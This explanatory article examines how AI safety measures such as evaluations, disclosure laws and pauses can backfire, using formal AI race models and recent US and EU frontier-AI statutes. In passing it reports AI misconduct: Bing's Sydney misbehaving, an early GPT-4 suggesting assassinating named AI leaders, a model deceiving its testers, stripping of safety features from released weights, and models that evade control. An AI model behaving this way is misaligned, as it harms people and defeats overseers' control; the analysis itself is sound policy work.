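# How AI safety measures can worsen competition and misuse

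## What it means for a safety measure to do harm

An AI safety measure is any rule, practice, publication or technical safeguard that people adopt to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Examples include statutes, companies' internal test procedures, research papers and chatbot filters. When a measure works, it does so by changing what a developer or a model does. It can also change the behavior of others, such as rival companies, criminals, foreign governments and political opponents. Some of their reactions cause harm, which can offset part of the measure's benefit or even exceed it.

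Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Testers give the model tasks and judge how far it gets. A worrying result is a reason to add safeguards or hold the model back.

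Evaluations inform most of the other measures. Disclosure means telling the public or an authority about a model, its test results or its failures, and it is mandatory when the law requires it. Standards prescribe how developers must test and secure their models, and a licensing regime adds a regulator who can refuse a release. A pause stops training or release for a time. Access limits restrict who may use a model and in what form. A company keeps control of a model it offers through a website but loses control if it publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites research showing that someone who has a language model's weights can remove most of its safety features with hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers. Safety research covers the technical work, much of it on alignment, which the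 same paper defines as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended.

### Side effects and the counterfactual

A side effect is a change that a measure causes but that is not its purpose. Only harmful side effects matter here. The baseline for judging them is a world in which nobody adopted the measure, not the world just before its adoption.

Suppose a developer publishes its evaluation results in March and a rival releases a poorly tested model in April. If the rival had set the April date a year earlier, the publication had no side effect, even though the release came soon after it. If the rival had planned to release in July and hurried after reading the results, the publication caused the release to happen three months early. In that case, only the extra harm from the haste counts, which is three more months of exposure plus whatever the skipped tests would have caught.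 Harm that the model would have done from July onwards anyway does not count.

A safety measure can be ineffective without doing harm. If every company ignores a standard and nobody else behaves differently because of it, the standard has no effect. It becomes harmful when people rely on it, for instance when a regulator drops a planned inspection because the standard exists.

What adopters knowingly give up for a safety measure should also be counted separately. A pause delays useful products, a strict filter refuses some legitimate questions, and testing takes staff and money. Anyone deciding whether to adopt a measure should weigh these losses, but they are not additional harm from AI. If a measure does lead to more harm from AI, that harm is a side effect even when the adopters foresaw it. For example, if legislators pass a mandatory disclosure law knowing that attackers will learn something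 from it, the resulting attacks still count as a side effect.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton made the related point in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) that unanticipated consequences need not be undesirable. Most later work on the subject builds on that paper. Merton also named two difficulties in studying such consequences. An observer has to establish that the action caused the consequence, and has to find out what the actor intended, since people tend to redescribe their aims once they know the outcome.

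Merton's list of reasons why people fail to foresee consequences applies fairly well to AI. The plainest reason is ignorance, as when a developer cannot see a rival's release schedule. Another is error, which often comes from habit, as when someone assumes that a practice that worked in one setting will work in the next. A third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person wants the immediate result so badly that they stop considering later ones. A legislature the week after an accident is in roughly this position. Basic values can have a similar effect, because someone who publishes out of a duty to be open may not ask what follows. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Merton's example was Marx, whose forecast of growing misery among workers helped to spread the labour organisation that slowed the process. A warning about AI is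 also a public prediction, and its audience includes people who would like to use what it warns about.

### The offset ratio

Deciding whether to drop a safety measure requires comparing the size of a side effect with the size of the benefit. The offset ratio is the harm a measure induces divided by the harm it directly prevents. The directly prevented harm is what would disappear if everyone else carried on exactly as before.

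Suppose a disclosure rule would directly prevent 10 expected incidents. Rivals respond with faster releases, which add 3 incidents, and attackers learn from the published material, which adds 2. The induced harm is 5, so the offset ratio is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. The rule still prevents 5 incidents on net, so losing half the benefit is a good reason to redesign it rather than repeal it. A measure backfires when the ratio is above 1, because total harm is then higher than it would have been without the measure.

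Several quite different changes would push this example over the line. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Harm induced | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.5 |
| Rivals react three times as strongly | 10 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 1.1 |
| The rule prevents less than its drafters hoped | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1.25 |
| Each attack does four times the damage of an ordinary incident | 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 1.1 |
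| A 5% chance that haste causes a disaster as bad as 120 incidents | 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1.1 |

The weak rule's harm is easy to overlook, since its side effects are no worse than before. It does more harm than good only because its benefit is so small. In the row with the disaster, the rule helps in 95 cases out of 100 but does harm on average. Showing that a measure will probably help is therefore not enough to justify it.

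A ratio of exactly 1 can describe a measure that works but does not change the outcome. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 and released that October, Karnofsky imagined ten AI companies with similar models, where a few of the companies have excellent protection against theft. A state that cannot steal from those companies steals from another, so the number of stolen models stays the same. Karnofsky concluded that protection against theft yields almost no safety benefit until all ten companies have it.

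The ratio should not be used to rank measures. A measure that prevents 2 incidents with a ratio of 0.1 has a net gain of 1.8, while the disclosure rule has a worse ratio of 0.5 but a net gain of 5.

### Two hard cases

Some measures make more harm visible. Suppose companies have 100 incidents a year and the public hears about 20 of them. The year after a reporting law takes effect, companies have 90 incidents and the public hears about 60. Reported incidents have tripled, though actual incidents have fallen by a tenth. Under the definition above, the additional reports are not a side effect, because the incidents they describe would have happened anyway. If a criminal copies a method from one of the reports, that crime is new and does count. The definition is clear, but applying it requires an estimate of how many incidents went unreported in the first year, and such estimates are often poor.

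Conversely, omitting a safety measure may do good. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, blatantly misbehaved in conversations. Guest and colleagues observe that Microsoft could apparently have improved its behavior with an existing method, training on human feedback, but suggest that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The episode did little damage and alerted many people to a problem that the same method might not solve in more capable systems. Fixing the chatbot would have directly prevented a small harm, but the lost warning would count as induced harm if, without it, people later failed to stop a worse system. That link is speculative and nobody has measured it, and this kind of argument could excuse leaving almost any fault in place.

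The other hard case is a measure that reduces accidents but increases misuse. Alignment makes an AI system do what its principal, whoever it answers to, wants. Better alignment reduces both accidents and misuse by customers when the principal is a company that forbids help with weapons, but when the principal is a totalitarian government, it means fewer malfunctions and more dependable mass surveillance. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. A similar problem can arise with users. They quote a tester of an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI apparently never meant to release that version.

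If a measure in the government case cuts accidents from 12 to 4 but raises abuses from 3 to 7, it prevents 8 harms and induces 4, so the ratio of induced to prevented harms is 0.5. This ratio treats an accident and an abuse as equally bad, though they may fall on entirely different people. If each abuse is more than twice as bad as an accident, the weighted ratio exceeds 1. No definition can determine how much weight an abuse should get, so the most useful thing an analyst can do is state the break-even weight, here 2, and let readers decide whether their own is above or below it.

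### How far to trust a claim of harm

People who work on AI safety have listed ways their own work could do harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards*, by Guest and colleagues, gives the most careful list, which has four problems. Alignment work could serve a bad principal, advance AI capabilities more than safeguards, or persuade decision-makers that a system is safer than it is. It could also bring a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough that releasing it benefits the developer but still too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues nonetheless expect that, with precautions, public support for alignment would be highly beneficial.

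A later forum post, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, is broader. Its eight entries include bad regulation, activism that polarises people against the cause, a breakdown of relations between humans and AI systems that come to resent control, and the role of safety concerns in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its author tentatively puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%.

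Karnofsky is more doubtful still. He co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, one of its founders. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked him whether a well-defined safety project could be 60% likely to help, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tends to think it is "worse than 51/49". He gave the example of alignment research, which "seems really nice" but might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or help a small group seize power. He fears both rogue AI and the wrong humans in charge, and a step that reduces one danger often increases the other. Most policies, for instance, either concentrate control over AI or spread it. He also expects further reflection to keep turning up new considerations, any of which could reverse the conclusion.

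How troubling this argument is depends on the aim against which a measure is judged. Karnofsky is talking about people who hope to improve the next several billion years. When Wiblin proposed judging alignment or security work over 20 to 50 years, Karnofsky largely agreed that odds like 60 to 40 become more reasonable as the aim narrows. An offset ratio for a disclosure rule, with a stated list of harms and a horizon of a few years, is narrower still, so his argument does not rule it out. It does rule out inferring from a ratio of 0.5 that the rule makes the far future better. *Quotes*, a forum compilation of recent remarks on backfire risks, goes further, claiming that nobody can weigh such effects precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad in expectation without an arbitrary judgement. That objection applies equally to claims that a measure is harmful.

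Such declarations also call for caution because opponents of reform have long made similar ones. The economist Albert Hirschman's lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), traced three stock objections to reform back to the French Revolution. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen what it is meant to improve (in the terms used here, an offset ratio above 1). The futility argument is that it will change nothing fundamental (a benefit near zero). The jeopardy argument is that it will endanger some earlier achievement (damage to something outside the measure's aim). Both political sides use these arguments, as Cass Sunstein's *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) also notes.

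Hirschman granted that perverse effects occur but thought them much rarer than claims of them. He reasoned that compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless, but hardly enough to increase fatal accidents overall. He thought such side effects usually reduce a measure's benefit without eliminating it. Policy-makers also learn from repeated decisions, so they tend to catch measures that go wrong. Most local accounts of a 1936 Colombian land law said that it had simply led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help, but when Hirschman went through the record, he found that the law had a number of real achievements.

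His lecture documents how often people make the perversity argument, but not how often the argument is true. The point about learning from repetition is also weaker for AI than for unemployment benefits, because some mistakes with AI allow no second try. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them the way it can withdraw a model from its website.

Acting on an unproven claim that a measure backfires can also do harm. Critics of English poor relief argued for decades that it created poverty, and in 1834 Parliament confined relief to workhouses harsh enough to deter applicants. Riots followed, and Hirschman judged that the new system did more harm than the idleness it was supposed to end.

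Writing later in The American Prospect, Hirschman recalled a memorandum from an American debate about docking the wages of absent fathers to pay child support. It listed every reaction its compilers could think of: fathers might press for abortions, take undeclared work, or vanish to another state under a new name. He remarked that we learn very little about how often such reactions will happen by imagining them. He wanted reformers to take the objections seriously, but to stop searching for more once the effort outweighed the likely benefit.

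Anyone who claims that an AI safety measure will backfire has to explain who will act differently, what they would have done otherwise, and how the difference leads to harm. They also need some evidence of how large that harm is compared with the harm the measure prevents. A defender who dismisses the side effect has to meet the same standard. For example, "publishing evaluations fuels the race" is only a slogan until someone identifies a rival and a release date that moved.

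## How knowing a rival's capabilities changes a race

Researchers have formally modeled the idea that publishing capabilities fuels a race, meaning a competition in which the advantage of being first is large enough to tempt developers or states to cut safety. The best-known argument that knowing about capabilities makes such a race more dangerous is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Later modelers kept much of the set-up but changed one or two assumptions, and found a wide range of conditions under which rivals behave more safely when they know their relative capabilities.

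### A race that the highest score always wins

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

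In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

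Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the stronger one ahead by D, and suppose the leader picks safety s. The laggard can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability s, which gives the laggard an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Or the laggard can overtake, but to make up the lead it has to set its own safety slightly below s − D, and its payoff is then about s − D. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

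s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and therefore a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance. In the close race, the teams' capabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.4, and the laggard could beat that by lowering its own safety to 0.39. The leader has to keep cutting safety until the laggard has none left to cut, which happens when the leader's safety reaches 0.1. If enmity were 0.5, the leader's safety would be 0.2 in the close race, and with a lead of 0.8 it could choose total safety and still win.

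Two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's behave quite differently. Each expects to win half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se (the difference between winning at safety s and letting the rival win at the same safety). The cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of races the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e), again with a ceiling of 1.

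The case of private information, where each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, falls in between. If both teams choose safety in proportion to capability, s = ax, rivals' scores lie between 0 and (1 − a)μ, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes a share ε/((1 − a)μ) of the rivals it might face. The expected gain from the cut is this share times the value of an extra win, eax, where e is enmity. Setting that gain equal to the expected loss from the cut, εx/μ, gives a = 1/(1 + e). When enmity is 1, a team's safety is half its capability. Weak teams cut corners because they fear they are behind, while strong teams have room to be careful.

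The effect of making private information public depends on the teams' capabilities. A leader with a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.45 when it doesn't know its rival's capability. It lowers safety to 0.1 if it learns that the rival's capability is 0.8, and raises it to 0.8 if it learns that the rival's capability is 0.1. Working out the paper's formulas for two teams shows that, averaged over all pairs, the two effects can cancel or either can be larger.

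| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, private | Disaster risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The larger μ is, the more capability affects the result and the less corner-cutting does. Public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in four of the six rows, makes no difference in one, and lowers the risk by about a quarter in one. Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but they acknowledge in the body that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

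According to the paper, public information is usually more dangerous than private information because the conditions for disaster arise more often. Under private information, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/μ², where μ is the importance of capability. Under public information, a disaster is likely whenever the top two teams are close together, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. More teams generally raise the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 4, the risk is 20% with no information, 33% with private information and 45% with public information.

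The safest case, in which developers don't know even their own capabilities, isn't really available today. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were close to total ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. A company that trains frontier models today knows a good deal about its own capabilities. The comparison that matters for disclosure policy is therefore between developers knowing only their own capabilities and also knowing their rivals', because policy can move a race from the first case toward the second or keep it from moving.

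### When the better performer can lose

The D/e result rests on the rule that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule and left most of the rest alone. Two states have capabilities x and choose safety s, and each has a net performance k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

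e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where the e being raised to a power is the mathematical constant 2.718 and has nothing to do with enmity. This is a logistic curve. It starts from even odds when the two performances are equal and rises smoothly as one state pulls ahead. The parameter m is decisiveness, which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the 2013 model returns, D/e included.

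The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are exactly matched, so each wins half the time. Cutting safety by ε then raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, because the logistic curve has slope m/4 at its midpoint. The rest of the calculation is the same as the earlier one for two ignorant teams, and it gives a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. The table sets enmity at 1.

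| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lead of 0.1 in net performance wins | Safety chosen in a dead heat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.05 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

In the 2013 model, competitors who know they are tied take no precautions. When m is 2, they take full precautions, because cutting them would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the added risk of disaster.

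Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two effects of revealing capabilities, much as the example of the 0.9 leader suggests. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and slash safety. The paper also shows how the balance between these effects shifts with decisiveness, m. Under public information, most of the danger comes from close races. These respond strongly to a fall in m, because a tiny performance lead no longer settles the outcome, and both sides quickly restore their precautions. Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states that cut safety because they suspect they are behind. A weak state expects a wide gap, and a modest fall in m hardly changes its odds across such a gap, so it keeps cutting safety. As m falls from a high level, the public race therefore becomes safer much faster than the private one, and at some point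 it becomes the safer of the two. When m is close to 0, nobody takes any risk in either case.

In the plotted example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is riskier until m reaches 6, and public information is riskier above that. Six is not an extreme value. It means that a lead of 0.1, a tenth of the whole range of safety, would win 65% of the time, and a lead of 0.5 would win 95% of the time. Anyone who thinks a clear technical advantage nearly always wins is therefore assuming conditions in which public information is riskier in this example.

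The 2013 formulas describe the limit of very high m. With the same two values, they give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public. So in this example, publicity does almost no damage in the case that first made people worry about it. It would do more damage with a larger μ. With μ at 2 and the same enmity, the limiting risk is 30% when capabilities are private and 38% when they are public.

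Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap between rivals. Their example of private information with a large gap is the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its 40. Their example of public information with a small gap is the space race. The United States learned from Sputnik how close the competition was and launched its own satellite within four months.

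These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the authors chose them to fill the four boxes. The missile case is even some evidence against it. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after Washington had learned that it was ahead. The episode does support a narrower point about credibility. The Soviet boasts were a kind of disclosure, but nobody could check them, so they caused the alarm of a close race without any of the calm that an accurate count might have brought.

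### How sharp is the finish line for AI developers?

One objection to the 2013 result is that it assumes the team with the higher score wins the entire prize, however small its lead. Teams that know where they stand will then give up nearly all their precautions to finish ahead. Ignorance looks protective in the model because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a given precaution will make any difference. But uncertainty about who will win has the same effect, because a slightly higher score no longer guarantees the prize. Secrecy then adds little protection, and it still leaves weak competitors guessing and cutting corners.

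The cliff has two parts, and one can flatten without the other. The first is how sharply the chance of winning responds to performance. The second is how much better it is to win than to come second, which these models call enmity (e), though it need not involve hostility. A company that loses the race may still have customers, in which case its enmity is low. Even in the original model, at an enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.1 allows safety of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2 allows total safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It represents the first part with technological uncertainty, σ, which takes the place of 1/m in the same logistic curve, and the second with the size of the winner's advantage, W.

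In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that the top AI labs regularly published capability results and kept investing in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They took this to mean that technological progress is uncertain enough to keep rivals from a race to the bottom. They may be right, but the labs' behavior is weak evidence about the value of m for AI developers. Low enmity or a large μ would produce the same behavior, and companies have reasons to fund safety work that these models leave out, such as keeping their researchers.

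The lead among frontier developers has also changed hands often. This may be reassuring, because if being ahead this year is a poor guide to who will be ahead next year, a small lead decides little, and decisiveness (m) is low for the contest as a whole. Runners-up have kept selling their models too, which suggests that e has been moderate. But the record may also be worrying, because a lead that changes hands often is usually small. If decisiveness rose, the developers would already be in the close race that is most dangerous when everyone can see it.

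Decisiveness can rise during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a weapon ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the US government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Spending soared, secrecy increased, and the project went ahead with the Trinity test although Edward Teller had worried that such a weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Their model holds decisiveness (m) fixed, and they leave letting it change to future work. Still, the example suggests that openness may do harm once everybody knows how to build a technology, even if it helped when nobody did.

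The case for openness in AI depends heavily on how developers expect the race to end. If they expect a series of model releases, each with its own winner and a decent income for the others, m and e are both modest and the case is fairly strong. If they believe that the first company to automate its own research will gain a permanent lead, m and e are both much higher, even if the belief is false. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could add to risk in this way. They advised favoring openness in the early, uncertain stages of a race. But they wrote in 2023, when they could cite experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and the case for their advice is weaker if the early stage is ending.

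The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality any developer that trains or releases a dangerous AI system might. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's precautions count too, and risk went up. Each side's caution now also benefits a rival it would rather see fail, so it takes fewer precautions. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and both sides' precautions count equally, safety falls to 55% of what it would otherwise have been (unless the ceiling of 1 applies).

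### Laggards who know that they are behind

In the cases so far, a wide gap has made the race safer, because a laggard that knows it can't win has no reason to cut corners. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race between two states in which a wide gap sometimes doesn't have this effect. Both states learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology its knowledge allows, or, once it has some knowledge to spare, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The first state to deploy successfully wins. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so both states have a reason to wait.

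A state that is far behind can only win before the leader finishes by deploying at the limit of its understanding. In one plotted set of values, each such attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful while knowing one step more than it needs to, and the risk per attempt falls to 1%. Whether it deploys before catching up depends on enmity multiplied by a measure of how well its existing technology works. When this product is very low, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no disaster. At middling values, the laggard waits but would deploy if it drew level, so a tie is riskier than a gap. When the product is high, the laggard deploys while still behind, which makes a gap riskier than a tie. The proof requires some further conditions, such as the cautious version being quite safe, but numerical runs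 suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

A footrace shows how knowing a rival's position affects the incentive to cheat. Runners who are neck and neck near the finish have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those hopelessly behind give up. The greatest temptation is for runners who are too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. In the 2013 model, a competitor in that position could do no direct harm because the lower score never wins. In this model, the trailing competitor can deploy and cause the disaster itself, and the leader, anticipating this, may deploy early to end the race first.

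This is a reason for caution about the part of the Emery-Xu result in which knowledge calms the race. Telling a hostile and fairly capable state that it has fallen behind might prompt it to gamble. Stafford and colleagues can't settle the point, because the two states in their model always see each other's knowledge, so they never compare visible positions with hidden ones. A state that only fears it is behind might gamble too, as the weak states do under private information.

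In their discussion, they also warn that openness can turn incapable laggards into capable ones. This can happen when openness reveals know-how as well as who is ahead. A test score shows a rival how good a model is, while a description of the training method helps the rival build one. The race models in this section mostly concern information about who is ahead, but an actual disclosure law may require some of both.

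### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, the players choose once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers can watch their rivals and react, which gives information another use. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. The danger comes from pushing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have built.

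If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point. At that point, the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while its unaware rival keeps going, and the danger continues because the frontier is still moving. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

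Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh describe transparency as "double-edged" when each firm also doubts whether the other would ever stop. A firm that can quickly detect a stop loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, but if both firms wait, neither provides that proof. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it.

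The second model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to current proposals for slowing AI down. Firms can change speed whenever they like, and safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only when the most capable deployed AI model is ahead of safety research. Pacing means that both firms advance at g and stay level with safety research. The paper then adds a delay L between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. If safety research advances at half the top speed and the delay is six months, that lead equals three months of progress at full speed, and the rival can't recover it by racing in response.

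Whether the delay matters depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk of disaster is low, each firm does better by racing, and no amount of visibility will keep them to a common pace. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain pacing at any delay, because even a firm that cheated successfully would face too much danger. At intermediate risk, under the conditions of the paper's proof, pacing holds only if the delay is below a threshold L*. In this range, a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress before deployment. The paper mentions embedded evaluators, outside testers such as the nonprofit METR who would track a company's research from within.

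This reverses the 2013 advice for a reason that Armstrong and colleagues had noticed. They suggested that teams keep their private knowledge secret in some situations, but added in a footnote that such secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements. Their model contains no agreements, so it includes the benefit of secrecy, which is preventing a panicked response to a close rival, but not this harm. Fudenberg and Koh include the harm, but their firms start level and know it, so none can be shocked to discover a close rival. In the real world, a disclosure would often both alarm a competitor and build trust. The news that a competitor's unreleased model is almost as good as one's own may also be the first proof that the competitor has kept to an agreed pace.

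Visibility also does not guarantee that firms in the model will avoid a race. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the deployment delay, so two firms that each expect the other to race will do so even when either could check on the other.

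## What mandatory disclosure tells competitors

In the race models, what rivals know about one another can make a race safer or more dangerous. A disclosure law has either effect only if rivals learn something new from it, early enough to act on it.

Developers can disclose four kinds of information. Capability information, such as a test score, shows who is ahead. Descriptions of safety methods show how a developer tests and protects its models. Incident reports describe failures, and release plans show what a developer will offer next and when. One document can contain several kinds of information. For example, an evaluation report may give a score and explain how the testers got the model to reach it.

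### Early results as a tip-off

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called for developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations and report the results, but it also listed the hazards of doing so, including that reporting results could make competitors less careful. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with one another.

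A company that shares safety results before release gives competitors notice of coming improvements, and they may rush out their own products with less safety work. The results can also show competitors that they have fallen behind, because dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general capability. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers is probably also good at ordinary programming, so a competitor that sees such a result may cut safety work to catch up.

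Shevlane and colleagues cited the race model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager for this second hazard. The model only partly supports this concern, since a laggard that discovers it is far behind may compete less. Shevlane and colleagues gave no example of a developer that rushed after reading a rival's evaluation, so their concern was a reasonable conjecture.

Its proposed remedy is selective disclosure between developers. They would promptly report unexpected alignment problems but describe the training only at a high level, unless a particular method was causing the problem. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed a threshold and withhold the details until deployment. If the threshold on some test is 50 points, a rival learns that the model scored at least 50, but not whether it scored 51 or 90. Alignment results reveal less about capabilities, but a report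 that a model skillfully deceived its testers would still show that it is capable of skillful deception.

Publishing evaluation materials carries a separate risk, because a rival could train its own model on the test questions, or copy the prompts and extra training that testers used to bring out a hidden ability. Attackers could use the same materials. A bare score is therefore safer to publish than a score with full instructions for reproducing it. Even a bare result can affect competition between states, because proof that a new kind of weapon is possible may attract investment in it. Shevlane and colleagues mention the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

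### What developers must disclose, and to whom

California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on frontier models that follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

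As of December 2026, only the California law is fully in effect. The New York law starts on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law starts the same day, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties begin only in 2028.

The EU's AI Act is already in force for general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, but the code is optional and they may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

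| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties from January 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Published by large developers | Safety framework; risk summary at release | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Summary of training content; summary of the safety report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
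| Filed confidentially | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full safety report by the time of release |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

**Capabilities.** California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

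A developer doesn't have to publish how well the model writes software or proves theorems. It also doesn't have to publish anything when it gives the model to outside testers, because the act's definition of deployment excludes this. A competitor may therefore not see the summary until release day, when it can also start using the model.

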